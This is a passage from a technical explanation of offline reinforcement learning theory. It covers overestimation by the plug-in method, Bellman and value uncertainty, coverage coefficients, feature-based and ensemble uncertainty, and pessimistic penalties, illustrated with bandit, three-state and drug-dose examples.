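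A bound of 1.02 is uninformative because a choice between rewards of 0 and 1 can never lose more than 1. Even unlimited data on the good arm would lower the bound only to 1.

The bound's close match with the true loss depends on the particular numbers, however. With three pulls of each bad arm, the margin for those arms is still above 1, so the bound stays at 1.02, yet the method now picks the good arm in about 99.9% of datasets and loses nothing. The bound has to stay high because it covers every bandit with these counts, and the counts alone cannot rule out a bandit whose 999 bad arms pay with probability 0.3 instead of 0.01. About 27 of those arms would then pay on all three pulls, and the plug-in method would choose one of them and lose 0.69.

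With six pulls of each inferior arm, the margin falls to 0.94 and the bound to 0.96. The loss in the original bandit can only be 0 or 0.98, so a bound of 0.96 implies that the method picks the good arm with probability at least 95%.

### Overestimation along the chosen policy's path

The loss itself depends only on how much the method overestimates the policy it chooses, so a more precise account can follow that policy alone. Jamieson does this for problems with a fixed number of stages $H$ and no discounting, such as a treatment lasting eight days. Jamieson assumes that the analyst knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and has at least one record of every action in every state at every stage. Only the transitions are uncertain. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the margin for action $a$ in state $s$ at stage $h$ is

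$$b_h(s,a) = H\sqrt{\frac{\log(8SAH/\delta)}{2\,n_h(s,a)}},$$

where $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of records. Let $w^\pi_h(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at stage $h$ in the true environment. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V^{\pi^*}(\rho) - V^{\hat\pi}(\rho) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sum_{s,a}\Big(w^{\pi^*}_h(s,a) + w^{\hat\pi}_h(s,a)\Big)\, b_h(s,a).$$

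The bound adds up the margins along the path the best policy would take and those along the path the learned policy would take. Other policies do not appear in it, however poorly the data cover them.

The proof splits the loss at the estimated value $\hat V$ of the chosen policy. One part, $\Delta_h = V^{*}_h - \hat V_h$, is the amount by which $\hat V$ falls short of the best true value from stage $h$ onwards. The other, $\Gamma_h = \hat V_h - V^{\hat\pi}_h$, is the overestimation of the chosen policy. Both values in $\Gamma_h$ include the same known reward for the same action, so they differ only through the transitions:

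$$\Gamma_h = (\hat P_h - P_h)V^{\hat\pi}_{h+1} + \hat P_h \Gamma_{h+1}.$$

Here $P_h V$ means the average of $V$ over the next state under the true transitions, and $\hat P_h V$ the same under the estimated ones, both for the action that $\hat\pi$ takes. The size of the first term is at most $b_h$. Replacing $\hat P_h$ with $P_h$ in the second term costs at most another $b_h$, which leaves

$$\Gamma_h \le P_h\Gamma_{h+1} + 2b_h.$$

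So the overestimation at one stage is at most two margins plus the expected overestimation at the next stage. Applying this bound repeatedly until the last stage adds up the margins along the path of $\hat\pi$. The argument for $\Delta_h$ is similar but follows $\pi^*$. Because the plug-in method maximises, $\hat V_h$ is at least as high as the model's estimate for taking the best policy's action and then continuing with $\hat\pi$.

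Hoeffding's inequality requires a quantity fixed in advance, but $V^{\hat\pi}_{h+1}$ depends on a policy learned from the data. Jamieson resolves this by noting that planning runs backwards from the last stage, so $V^{\hat\pi}_{h+1}$ depends only on records from later stages. The records at stage $h$ are independent of those, so $V^{\hat\pi}_{h+1}$ can be treated as fixed when the inequality is applied to them.

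Jin and colleagues go further and replace the inequality with an exact equation. It applies to any method that produces estimated values $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ and a policy to match, including methods that do not maximise. They define the one-step error as

$$\iota_h(s,a) = \mathbb E\big[r_h + \hat V_{h+1}(s') \,\big|\, s,a\big] - \hat Q_h(s,a).$$

This compares the estimate $\hat Q_h$ with the result of one step in the true environment, starting from the method's own estimates for the next stage. A negative error means that the method overestimates the pair. Writing $\mathbb E_\pi$ for the average over the path of policy $\pi$ in the true environment, the suboptimality is

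$$\underbrace{-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_a \hat Q_h(s_h,a)\big(\pi^*_h(a \mid s_h) - \hat\pi_h(a \mid s_h)\big)\Big]}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

The spurious correlation term adds up the overestimates along the path of the chosen policy, and it tends to be positive because of the optimizer's curse. The intrinsic uncertainty adds up the underestimates along the path of the best policy, which does not depend on the data. The optimisation error measures how far the method falls short of maximising its own estimates. It is never positive for the plug-in method, which always takes the action with the highest estimate.

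We can check this with the 1,000-arm bandit. Suppose the good arm's average is exactly 0.99 and the method picks a bad arm with an average of 1. The overestimate of the chosen arm is $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$, the underestimate of the good arm is 0, and the optimisation error is $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$. These add up to the true loss of 0.98, which comes almost entirely from the spurious correlation.

The decomposition also connects the other two bounds. Its spurious correlation term equals $\hat V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\hat\pi}$, the second gap in the proof of the general bound, and its other two terms sum to the infimum term there. For Jamieson's problem, the size of $\iota_h$ is at most $b_h$. Substituting this into the decomposition gives the same bound without the factor of 2, because each pair on a path then contributes only one margin.

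These exact expressions contain no supremum. The supremum enters because the method's choice of policy depends on the data, so a guarantee given in advance has to cover every policy it might choose. Once the method has chosen a policy, the analyst can replace the supremum in the plug-in bound with that policy's value uncertainty. In the rare datasets where none of the 999 bad arms gave a reward, the method picks the good arm, and the bound falls from 1.02 to 0.046. In all other datasets, the chosen arm was pulled only once, so the bound stays at 1.02.

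*Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures how much the full supremum can overstate the difficulty even when the data cover every pair. It studies problems with $H$ stages whose transitions are the same at each stage. For methods that estimate a model, bringing the error of every policy below $\varepsilon$ requires an amount of data proportional to at least

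$$\frac{H^2 S}{d_m\, \varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating values accurately only for policies close to the best one in the empirical model takes about $H^2/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$, ignoring logarithms, and this is enough for the plug-in method to choose well. With 60 states, estimating every policy's value accurately would take about 60 times as much data. Both amounts are inversely proportional to $d_m$, so even the smaller one depends on how well the data cover the rarest state-action pair.

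### Whether real tasks come near the bound

A tight bound can still be far above the loss in most problems. Buckman and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the loss in real tasks will usually come close to the bound. They assume that an enormous number of policies are bad, many are mediocre and only a few are good. They also assume that most policies have high value uncertainty, because there are many states and data are expensive. The plug-in method will then overestimate some of the uncertain policies and pick one of them, which will probably be bad because good policies are rare. They make this argument informally and do not state or prove it as a theorem.

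The evidence on the pyramid is mixed. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) tested 1,900 policies and 100 random walks in small artificial environments. In two environments, the scores formed roughly a bell curve. In another, they clustered around 0, 0.5 and 1, so high scores were common. In a fourth, which came closest to a pyramid, the scores were very lopsided and many policies did worse than moving at random. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (2020) drew 10,000 neural networks with random weights for each network design and ranked them by average score. The ranked scores rose smoothly, which is compatible with either a pyramid or a bell curve, and random networks are not a representative sample of all policies.

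The shape matters because under a bell curve a policy picked blindly would be mediocre, and its loss could be well below the bound. Buckman and colleagues, for example, draw the average reward of each move in their grid from a distribution with mean 0.75. A policy chosen without regard to rewards therefore has an expected value of 75. Since no policy can exceed 100, its expected loss is at most 25. The supremum term can be as high as 100 on the same grid if the data don't include the moves that some policy makes from the start.

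The second premise is easier to satisfy, but partly because the error bounds are so loose. Suppose 2,000 transitions were spread evenly over the grid's 256 state-action pairs, about eight each. With $\delta = 0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the error of a single step of value estimation at about 77 out of 100, before errors accumulate over later steps. By this measure every policy's value is highly uncertain, yet Buckman and colleagues found that the plug-in method performs well when a random policy collects the data. High value uncertainty means that a large error is consistent with the data, but the actual error may be much smaller.

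The argument also treats the plug-in method's choice almost as a random draw from the uncertain policies. In practice, the method's estimates contain real information as well as errors. The method avoids moves that the data show are bad, and policies overlap enough that this information affects a great many of them.

Buckman and colleagues also point to several deep reinforcement learning studies that found overestimation, typically together with poor performance. This supports their account of what goes wrong, but it does not establish that losses come close to the bound. In their own experiments, however, the plug-in method was nearly optimal on Freeway, one of four simple video games they used, when the data came from a partly random policy.

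The loss depends heavily on what happens when a policy leaves the recorded behaviour. In the earlier example of expert data on the grid, the expert earned 0.9 per step, and the plug-in policy made an unrecorded move on about 17 of the 64 squares. If those moves earn 0.75 on average, the policy loses little. Suppose instead that any unrecorded move ends the run with no further reward, as a crash would. If the policy is equally likely to be on any square at each step, it collects about 2.4 in total while the expert collects 90, so the loss is close to the largest possible.

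## Measuring how uncertain the data leave each policy

The guarantee for the plug-in method is useful only if the analyst can compute the value uncertainty $\mu^\pi(\rho)$ from the dataset. Buckman and colleagues compute it by first bounding the error of a single step of value estimation, then adding up these bounds along the path the policy would follow. They call the single-step bound *Bellman uncertainty*.

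### The error of a single step

Suppose someone supplies a list $v$ of values for the next states, each between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The plug-in estimate of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then receiving $v$ is an average over the $n(s,a)$ records of that pair:

$$\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') = \frac{1}{n(s,a)} \sum_{i:\, s_i = s,\, a_i = a} \big(r_i + \gamma v(s'_i)\big).$$

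With rewards between 0 and 1, every term in this average lies between 0 and $1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma) = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The expected value of each term is the true one-step value, $r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average can stray from it. A union bound over the $SA$ state-action pairs then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an error at every pair of at most

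$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2SA/\delta)}{2\,n(s,a)}},\; 1\right\}.$$

The cap of $1/(1-\gamma)$ on the error holds whatever the data, because the estimate and the true one-step value both lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. It is the only limit on the error for a state-action pair with no records.

### Adding the errors along a policy's path

To get from one step to a whole policy, write $a = \pi(s)$ and compare the true and estimated values:

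$$V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s) = \underbrace{\Big(r + \gamma \sum_{s'} P\, V^\pi\Big) - \Big(\hat r + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P\, V^\pi\Big)}_{\text{error of one step, with } v = V^\pi} + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big(V^\pi(s') - \hat V^\pi(s')\big).$$

The size of the one-step error is at most $u(s,a)$. What remains is the same difference one step later, averaged over the estimated transitions. Substituting repeatedly shows that the total error is at most the solution of

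$$\mu^\pi(s) = u(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, \mu^\pi(s').$$

This is the Bellman equation of the empirical model with uncertainty in place of reward, so a program that computes a policy's value can also compute the policy's uncertainty. Averaging $\mu^\pi(s)$ over the starting states gives $\mu^\pi(\rho)$.

If every pair on the path has the same Bellman uncertainty $u$, the total is $u/(1-\gamma)$. Since $u$ already contains one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, value uncertainty grows with the square of the effective horizon, and the number of records needed to offset it grows with the fourth power. In a problem with six pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, limiting the error to a tenth of the range of possible values takes about 27,000 records per pair when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 2.7 million when $\gamma = 0.99$.

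### Three states and two actions

Consider an environment with three states, two actions A and B, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Values lie between 0 and 10, and every run starts in state 1. In the records, action A always leads from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to state 3, and then stays in state 3. Action B has the same effect in states 2 and 3, but nobody tried it in state 1.

| Pairs | Records of each | Bellman uncertainty |
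|---|---|---|
| A in states 1, 2 and 3 | 10,000 | 0.166 |
| B in states 2 and 3 | 100 | 1.66 |
| B in state 1 | 0 | 10 |

There are eight policies that never randomise. These four show how the uncertainty accumulates:

| Action in states 1, 2, 3 | Calculation | Value uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | $0.166/(1-0.9)$ | 1.66 |
| A, B, A | $0.166 + 0.9 \times 1.66 + 0.81 \times 1.66$ | 3.00 |
| A, A, B | $0.166 + 0.9 \times 0.166 + 0.81 \times 16.6$ | 13.7 |
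| B, A, A | $10 + 0.9 \times 1.66$ | 11.5 |

The data determine the value of the policy that always takes A to within about 1.7 out of 10. They don't narrow down the value of the policy that starts with the untried action, even though it takes only well-recorded actions afterwards. The formula gives this second policy an uncertainty of 11.5, which is larger than the whole range of values, so the analyst can replace it with 10. The result exceeds 10 because the formula adds the uncertainty of later steps to the 10 for the first step, which already allows for the worst possible future.

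The total of 11.5 is also based on the analyst assuming that the untried action leads to state 2 or 3. If the analyst treats all three states as equally likely results, the policy sometimes returns to state 1 and takes the untried action again, which raises the total to 15.7.

The policies (A, B, A) and (A, A, B) each use one action with 100 records. (A, B, A) takes that action once, which adds moderate uncertainty. (A, A, B) takes it at every step from the third onwards, so any error in the average of those 100 records recurs for the rest of the run, and the uncertainty exceeds 10. A policy may therefore need far more than 100 records of an action it repeats forever, even though 100 can be enough for an action it takes once.

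At least one policy has an uncertainty of 10, so the supremum term is 10 and the plug-in guarantee is vacuous, even with 30,200 records. The infimum term is at most 1.66 if A, A, A is the best policy.

### One value function or all of them

The Hoeffding argument above assumes that $v$ is fixed before the data arrive. This holds for a single policy chosen in advance, because the derivation uses the true value function $v = V^\pi$, which does not depend on the dataset. The supremum term needs a stronger argument, because the bound must hold for the value functions of all policies at once.

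Buckman and colleagues' definition of Bellman uncertainty requires the limit to hold for all policies and all $v$ simultaneously. The formula they derive in Appendix B.1 does not meet this definition, because it takes a union only over state-action pairs, for one fixed $v$.

The repair is simple. For a given dataset, the one-step error is

$$r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, v(s'),$$

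which changes linearly with each entry of $v$. Its absolute value must therefore be largest when every entry is at one end of its range, either 0 or $1/(1-\gamma)$. There are $2^S$ such lists, and a limit that holds for all of them holds for every $v$ in between. Including them in the union bound gives

$$u_{\text{all}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2SA/\delta) + S\ln 2}{2\,n(s,a)}},\; 1\right\}.$$

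This version covers every policy, including those that randomise and those that a method picks after seeing the data.

Covering every value function raises the uncertainty of always taking A only slightly in the three-state example, from 1.66 to 1.94. The effect is larger with many states. On the grid of 64 squares and four moves, the limit from Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed $v$ drops below the cap once a pair has 5 records, but the limit for all $v$ needs 27. In the earlier example with 2,000 transitions spread evenly over this grid, covering every value function raises the one-step limit from 77 out of 100 to the full 100.

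As $S$ grows, the extra factor in the margin approaches a multiple of $\sqrt S$, the factor that Buckman and colleagues mention for bounding the transitions directly. The amount of data needed therefore grows in proportion to $S$. *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reached a similar result for problems with $H$ stages. Its error bound over all deterministic policies shrinks as $\sqrt{H^3S^2A/n}$ with $n$ recorded episodes, which implies $S$ times as much data as the known minimum for finding the best policy. The lower bound in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* also contains this factor of $S$. In practice, constants and logarithms reduce the increase. With 60 states and two actions, the formula above requires about 5.9 times as many records as the fixed-$v$ version, rather than 60 times as many.

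A method that only has to control the error for its own final estimate can avoid most of this increase in the bound. But the final estimate depends on the same records as the average it multiplies, so Hoeffding-type inequalities do not apply directly. Chen and colleagues handle this with a leave-one-out argument, which compares the estimate with a substitute that does not depend on the records in question. Hoeffding-type inequalities apply to the substitute, and the two are close enough for the bound to carry over to the estimate. The resulting bound has a logarithm of the dataset's size in place of the term $S\ln 2$.

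### Tighter limits from the same records

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest data that could occur within the range. A *Bernstein* inequality uses the variance actually observed, and leads to a margin of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of } v(s')}{n(s,a)}} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,n(s,a)},$$

as Chen and colleagues write it for known rewards, leaving out logarithms and constants. If the next state hardly affects future value, the variance is small and the margin soon falls well below Hoeffding's.

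In the three-state example, the recorded transitions never vary, so only the rewards add noise, and their standard deviation is at most about 0.5. A standard Bernstein inequality for unknown variance reduces the uncertainty of always taking A from 1.66 to at most 0.32. But for a pair with 100 records, the one-step margin could be as high as 1.63, hardly better than the 1.66 from Hoeffding's inequality, because the second term of the Bernstein bound dominates at that sample size. The limit for the untried action stays at 10. Better inequalities therefore help most where data are already plentiful and do little for the badly covered policies that determine the supremum.

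Randomising can also lower the uncertainty. Suppose a state has two actions with two records each. Buckman and colleagues show that if the limit applies to the state's average as a whole, the margin for choosing the first action with probability $\xi$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\xi^2}{2} + \frac{(1-\xi)^2}{2}}.$$

This equals 0.71 for either action alone but 0.5 for an even mixture, because independent errors in the two averages partly cancel. Errors in different states can also cancel, but the sum along the path does not account for this. A direct limit on the whole value would be tighter, but Buckman and colleagues point out that it would no longer break down state by state, which the usual planning algorithms need in order to converge.

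### From counts to coverage

We can predict these uncertainties from how the data were collected, before looking at a particular dataset. Let $C^\pi$ be the coverage ratio of a single policy $\pi$, defined as the largest value of $d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs. Here $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time the policy spends at a pair, and $d^D(s,a)$ is that pair's share of the data.

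With $N$ records, the count of each pair is about $N d^D(s,a)$, which is at least $N d^\pi(s,a)/C^\pi$. Putting this count into the fixed-$v$ formula and adding up over the policy's path gives, for a policy that never randomises, a value uncertainty of at most about

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^\pi \ln(2SA/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

A policy that visits some state-action pair ten times as frequently as the pair appears in the data may therefore need ten times as many records to evaluate as a policy whose visit frequencies match the data. The largest such ratio for the best policy is $C^\star$, and the largest for any policy is the all-policy coefficient $C$.

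Early theory of batch reinforcement learning relied on all-policy coverage. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to Rémi Munos in 2003 and use a simple version of it. They require that, at every time step and for every policy, the probability of being at a pair is at most $C$ times its probability in the data. They then analyse fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a function to the observed rewards plus the discounted values from the previous round. To bring the loss below $\varepsilon$, it needs a number of records proportional to

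$$\frac{C \ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate value functions. The guarantee also requires that a step of value iteration never leads outside the set of candidates.

Checking coverage separately at each time step can make good data look poor. Suppose a process cycles through 60 states in a fixed order, with one action in each, and the data are spread evenly over the states. At each step the process is certain to be in one particular state, which has 1/60 of the data, so the ratio of the state's probability to its share of the data is 60. Over a whole run with $\gamma = 0.99$, the process spends at most 2.2% of its discounted time in any one state, and the largest ratio falls to 1.3. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) switched from single steps to whole runs and replaced the maximum ratio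 with the average of the squared ratio over the data, which is 1.03 in this example.

Even with a more careful definition, some environments do not allow good all-policy coverage, however the data are collected. Chen and Jiang consider a tree in which each action leads down a different branch and only the leaves give rewards. Each leaf gives a reward with probability 1/2, except one that does so slightly more often. With two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, their tree has ten levels of decisions and 1,024 leaves. Even if the analyst could choose the data distribution, some leaf would receive at most 1/1,024 of the records. Some policy always reaches that leaf, so $C$ is at least 1,024. For $\gamma = 0.99$, this lower bound is about $10^{30}$.

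Some very large environments do allow a small $C$. Chen and Jiang describe tasks in which a program sees images generated from a small number of hidden states, such as positions in a maze. For these tasks, there is always a data distribution with $C$ equal to the number of hidden states times the number of actions. In a maze with 64 positions and four moves, that is 256, however many different images the program can see.

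By 2020, researchers were objecting that the requirement applied even to policies nobody wanted. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a two-armed bandit in which the behaviour policy mostly plays the good arm. The coefficient is large only because of the policy that plays the bad arm. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced the single-policy coefficient.

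The sharpest result for finite tables of states and actions now uses this coefficient. Chen and colleagues show that a method that penalises thinly covered pairs can bring its loss below $\varepsilon$ with a number of records proportional, apart from logarithms, to

$$\frac{S\,C^\star}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

They also prove that no method can do substantially better. With fewer than a fixed fraction of this number of samples, every method loses more than $\varepsilon$ in some environment with probability at least 1/4. Under the Hoeffding calculation above, the number of samples would grow as the fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Using variances reduces this to the third power, which cuts the data needed by a factor of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

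Using a modified coefficient can further reduce the number of records required. Suppose the best policy spends nearly all its time in one of 60 states, while the data are spread evenly over 120 state-action pairs. Then $C^\star$ is about 120, even though that one state has plenty of records. Chen and colleagues describe a "clipped" coefficient that caps each pair's share of the policy's time at $1/S$. In this example it equals 2, and the required number of records falls by a factor of 60.

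### Using features in place of counts

Counts treat every pair as unrelated to every other. If the analyst knows how the pairs are related, records of one can reduce the uncertainty about another. The simplest case describes each pair by a list of numbers, or features, $\phi(s,a)$, and assumes that values are a weighted sum of them. The margin at a pair is then proportional to

$$\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^N \phi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top.$$

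Jin and colleagues use this margin, adding a small constant to the diagonal of $\Lambda$ so that the inverse exists. If each pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of the counts, and the margin is again proportional to $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$.

Suppose a drug's benefit is a straight-line function of its dose, and the data contain 100 patients who received no drug and 100 who received 50 mg. The features are the constant 1 and the dose.

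| Dose | Actual records | Square root in the margin | Equivalent number of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 100 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 25 mg | 0 | 0.07 | 200 |
| 50 mg | 100 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 100 mg | 0 | 0.22 | 20 |
| 500 mg | 0 | 1.35 | 0.6 |

A count-based limit provides no information about 100 mg. With the straight-line model, the existing data are as informative about 100 mg as 20 direct observations would be, but less informative about 500 mg than a single direct observation.

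The coverage of a whole policy can be better still. Jiang and Xie start from an exact relation between the error in a policy's total value and the error of single steps. For any estimated value function $f$, the total error is the average one-step error over the pairs that the policy visits, divided by $1-\gamma$. Positive and negative one-step errors cancel in this average. When the errors are linear in the features, only the policy's average feature vector $\bar\phi_\pi$ matters, and the coverage coefficient is at most

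$$\bar\phi_\pi^\top\, \Sigma_D^{-1}\, \bar\phi_\pi, \qquad \Sigma_D = \Lambda/N.$$

A policy that gives 0 mg or 100 mg with equal probability has an infinite ordinary ratio $C^\pi$, because the data contain no doses of 100 mg. But this coefficient is 2, because the policy's average dose is 50 mg, which the data cover well. Jiang and Xie also give a stricter coefficient, which requires the data to cover every combination of features the policy uses. It is 5.2 here, and it is the appropriate one if the estimates must be accurate at individual doses and not just for the policy as a whole.

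All these figures assume that the straight line is correct. If the drug becomes toxic above 60 mg, the margin for 100 mg is wrong, and more patients at 0 and 50 mg would narrow it without correcting the error. With several steps, the assumption becomes stronger because the set of candidate functions must contain the result of one Bellman update of each of its members, a property called *Bellman completeness*. Jiang and Xie point out that adding functions can destroy this property, since the set must also contain the update of each new function. An analyst who doubts the features therefore cannot rely on adding more of them to make the limit safer.

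### What ensembles of neural networks measure

Neither kind of limit applies directly to a neural network, which learns its own features. With detailed states such as images or full health records, nearly every count is 0 or 1. Even when a state recurs, its count is a poor measure of uncertainty, because each update to the network also changes the estimates for other states. Buckman and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the only Bellman uncertainty anyone could compute for a neural network was the cap, $1/(1-\gamma)$. If every state-action pair has that value, every policy has an uncertainty of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the calculation cannot distinguish policies the data cover well from those they cover poorly.

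The network's training loss is not a substitute for the one-step error. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate for a state-action pair and the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Chen and Jiang show that its average equals the squared one-step error plus a term for the randomness of the next state. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A correct value function has no one-step error at this pair, but its average loss there is $0.9^2 \times 25 \approx 20$. Separating the two terms would require drawing two independent next states from the same pair, which is possible with a simulator but not with a log of hospital patients.

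The common alternative is an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Their estimates should differ more where there are fewer records, so the analyst uses the spread among the estimates as the measure of uncertainty.

A recent example uses the smallest possible ensemble. Many offline methods already train two networks, and Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take half the gap between their estimates as the standard deviation. They subtract this from the average of the two, with a weight of 1 in all their tests:

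$$\frac{Q_1 + Q_2}{2} - \frac{|Q_1 - Q_2|}{2} = \min(Q_1, Q_2).$$

Their lower confidence bound is therefore the smaller of the two estimates. They argue that the resulting updates stay bounded and converge, but this does not show that the true value is above the bound with any particular probability. If the two errors were independent and equally likely to have either sign, both networks would overestimate the value of a given pair a quarter of the time, and the bound would then be too high. Taking the smallest of more estimates would make this less likely. Under the same assumption, 12 networks would keep the chance of any failure among 120 pairs below 5%.

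The errors are not independent, though, because all the networks learn from the same records. In the bandit with 1,000 arms, a bad arm may have been pulled only once, with a lucky result. Every network that fits this record will estimate the arm's value at about 1, so the spread is close to zero while the true error is 0.99. The spread measures how much the estimates depend on the random starting point, but it doesn't measure chance variation in the data, which affects all the networks alike.

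Training each network on a different random resample of the dataset partly addresses this. A resample as large as the original omits any given record about 37% of the time, so some networks would be trained without the lucky pull. Their estimates for that arm would depend on their initial weights and on how they generalise from other arms. The spread of estimates across networks would increase, but no inequality relates its size to the true error.

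Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 has not closed this gap. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that applying the limits for linear features to arbitrary deep-network features can produce misleading confidence. Steier proposes fitting a linear value function and checking whether its one-step errors on held-out data grow with the length of the task, which would indicate that the features are inadequate. This check can reveal a bad fit where there are data, but the largest uncertainties concern actions absent from the data. Steier also lists as an open problem finding guarantees for very large networks under conditions that an analyst could verify from the data. Chen and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings.

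Zhang, Huang and Zhang support their method by showing that it improves scores on standard benchmarks. Higher scores show that the policy got better, but a penalty can improve the policy without being a valid limit on the error. Testing the limit would require running the policy many times from each of many states and counting how often its true value falls below the claimed bound. That is possible in a simulator, but not with a fixed dataset alone.

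## Penalising uncertain policies

In the 1,000-arm bandit, a lower confidence bound rule picks the good arm because it subtracts each arm's margin from its average. Buckman and colleagues extend this rule from arms to policies by subtracting the Bellman uncertainty at every step of value estimation. They call this the pessimism principle. The upper confidence bound algorithm in online learning adds a similar margin instead of subtracting it.

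### The penalised estimate and its guarantee

Let $\alpha$ be a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the penalty. For a policy that never randomises, the penalised value $\tilde V^\pi$ solves

$$\tilde V^{\pi}(s) = \hat r(s,\pi(s)) - \alpha\, u(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, \tilde V^{\pi}(s').$$

This is the plug-in equation with every reward reduced by $\alpha u$, so a planning program for the empirical model can run unchanged on the reduced rewards. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the plug-in method.

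The reductions add up along the policy's path in the same way as rewards do, and their discounted total is $\alpha$ times the value uncertainty:

$$\tilde V^{\pi} = \hat V^{\pi} - \alpha\, \mu^{\pi}.$$

The guarantee follows in two lines. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every plug-in estimate is within $\mu^\pi$ of the true value, and then

$$V^{\pi} - \tilde V^{\pi} = (V^{\pi} - \hat V^{\pi}) + \alpha\mu^{\pi} \le (1+\alpha)\,\mu^{\pi},$$

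$$\tilde V^{\pi} - V^{\pi} = (\hat V^{\pi} - V^{\pi}) - \alpha\mu^{\pi} \le (1-\alpha)\,\mu^{\pi}.$$

The penalty makes underestimates worse and overestimates smaller. Using $\tilde V^\pi(\rho)$ as the proxy in the general bound for choices made from estimates gives Theorem 3 of Buckman and colleagues:

$$\text{SubOpt} \le \inf_{\pi}\Big(V^{\pi^*}(\rho) - V^{\pi}(\rho) + (1+\alpha)\,\mu^{\pi}(\rho)\Big) + (1-\alpha)\,\sup_{\pi}\,\mu^{\pi}(\rho).$$

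At $\alpha = 1$ the supremum term disappears, but the uncertainty in the infimum term is multiplied by 2. That uncertainty is small as long as the data determine the value of one good policy.

For the 1,000-arm bandit, the margins are 0.023 for the good arm and 1 for each bad arm, so the bound comes to:

| $\alpha$ | Infimum term | Supremum term | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 | 1 | 1.02 |
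| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.046 | 0 | 0.05 |

The same calculation works with transitions. Take the earlier environment with three states, where nobody tried action B in state 1, and suppose that A earns 0.8 at every step and B earns less in states 2 and 3. Always taking A is worth 8. If the analyst fills in the missing entry with a reward of 1 and a move to state 2, starting with B has a plug-in value of $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$, so the plug-in method chooses it. The value uncertainties, using the version that covers every value function, are 1.94 for always taking A and 11.75 for starting with B. At full strength the penalised values are therefore 6.06 and −3.55, and the penalised method chooses A. If A is truly best, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 3.9 out of a possible 10, whereas the plug-in bound is above 10 and so rules out no possible loss.

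### How strong the penalty should be

Raising $\alpha$ can never raise this bound. If we increase $\alpha$ by a small amount $\eta$ and keep the policy that attained the infimum, its contribution rises by $\eta$ times its uncertainty. The supremum term falls by $\eta$ times the largest uncertainty of any policy, which is at least as great. Letting the infimum switch to another policy can only lower the total. By this measure, penalising at full strength is always best or tied for best.

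Yet Buckman and colleagues remark that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between the two extremes. That can't follow from their theorem, so it must rest on slack in the bound, the difference between what the bound allows and what actually happens. The slack is large in the 1,000-arm bandit. Any $\alpha$ above about 0.01 pushes a lucky bad arm below the good one. At $\alpha = 0.02$ the method picks the good arm in practically every dataset and loses nothing, but the bound is still 1.00.

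A three-armed bandit shows how too strong a penalty can hurt. Arm A is worth 0.9 and has 100 records, arm B is worth 0.8 and has 10,000, and arm C is worth 0.1 and has a single record, whose reward happened to be 1. Suppose the averages for A and B are exactly right. With $\delta = 0.05$, the margins for A, B and C are 0.155, 0.015 and 1.

| $\alpha$ | Penalised estimates of A, B, C | Choice | True loss | Bound |
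|---|---|---|---|---|
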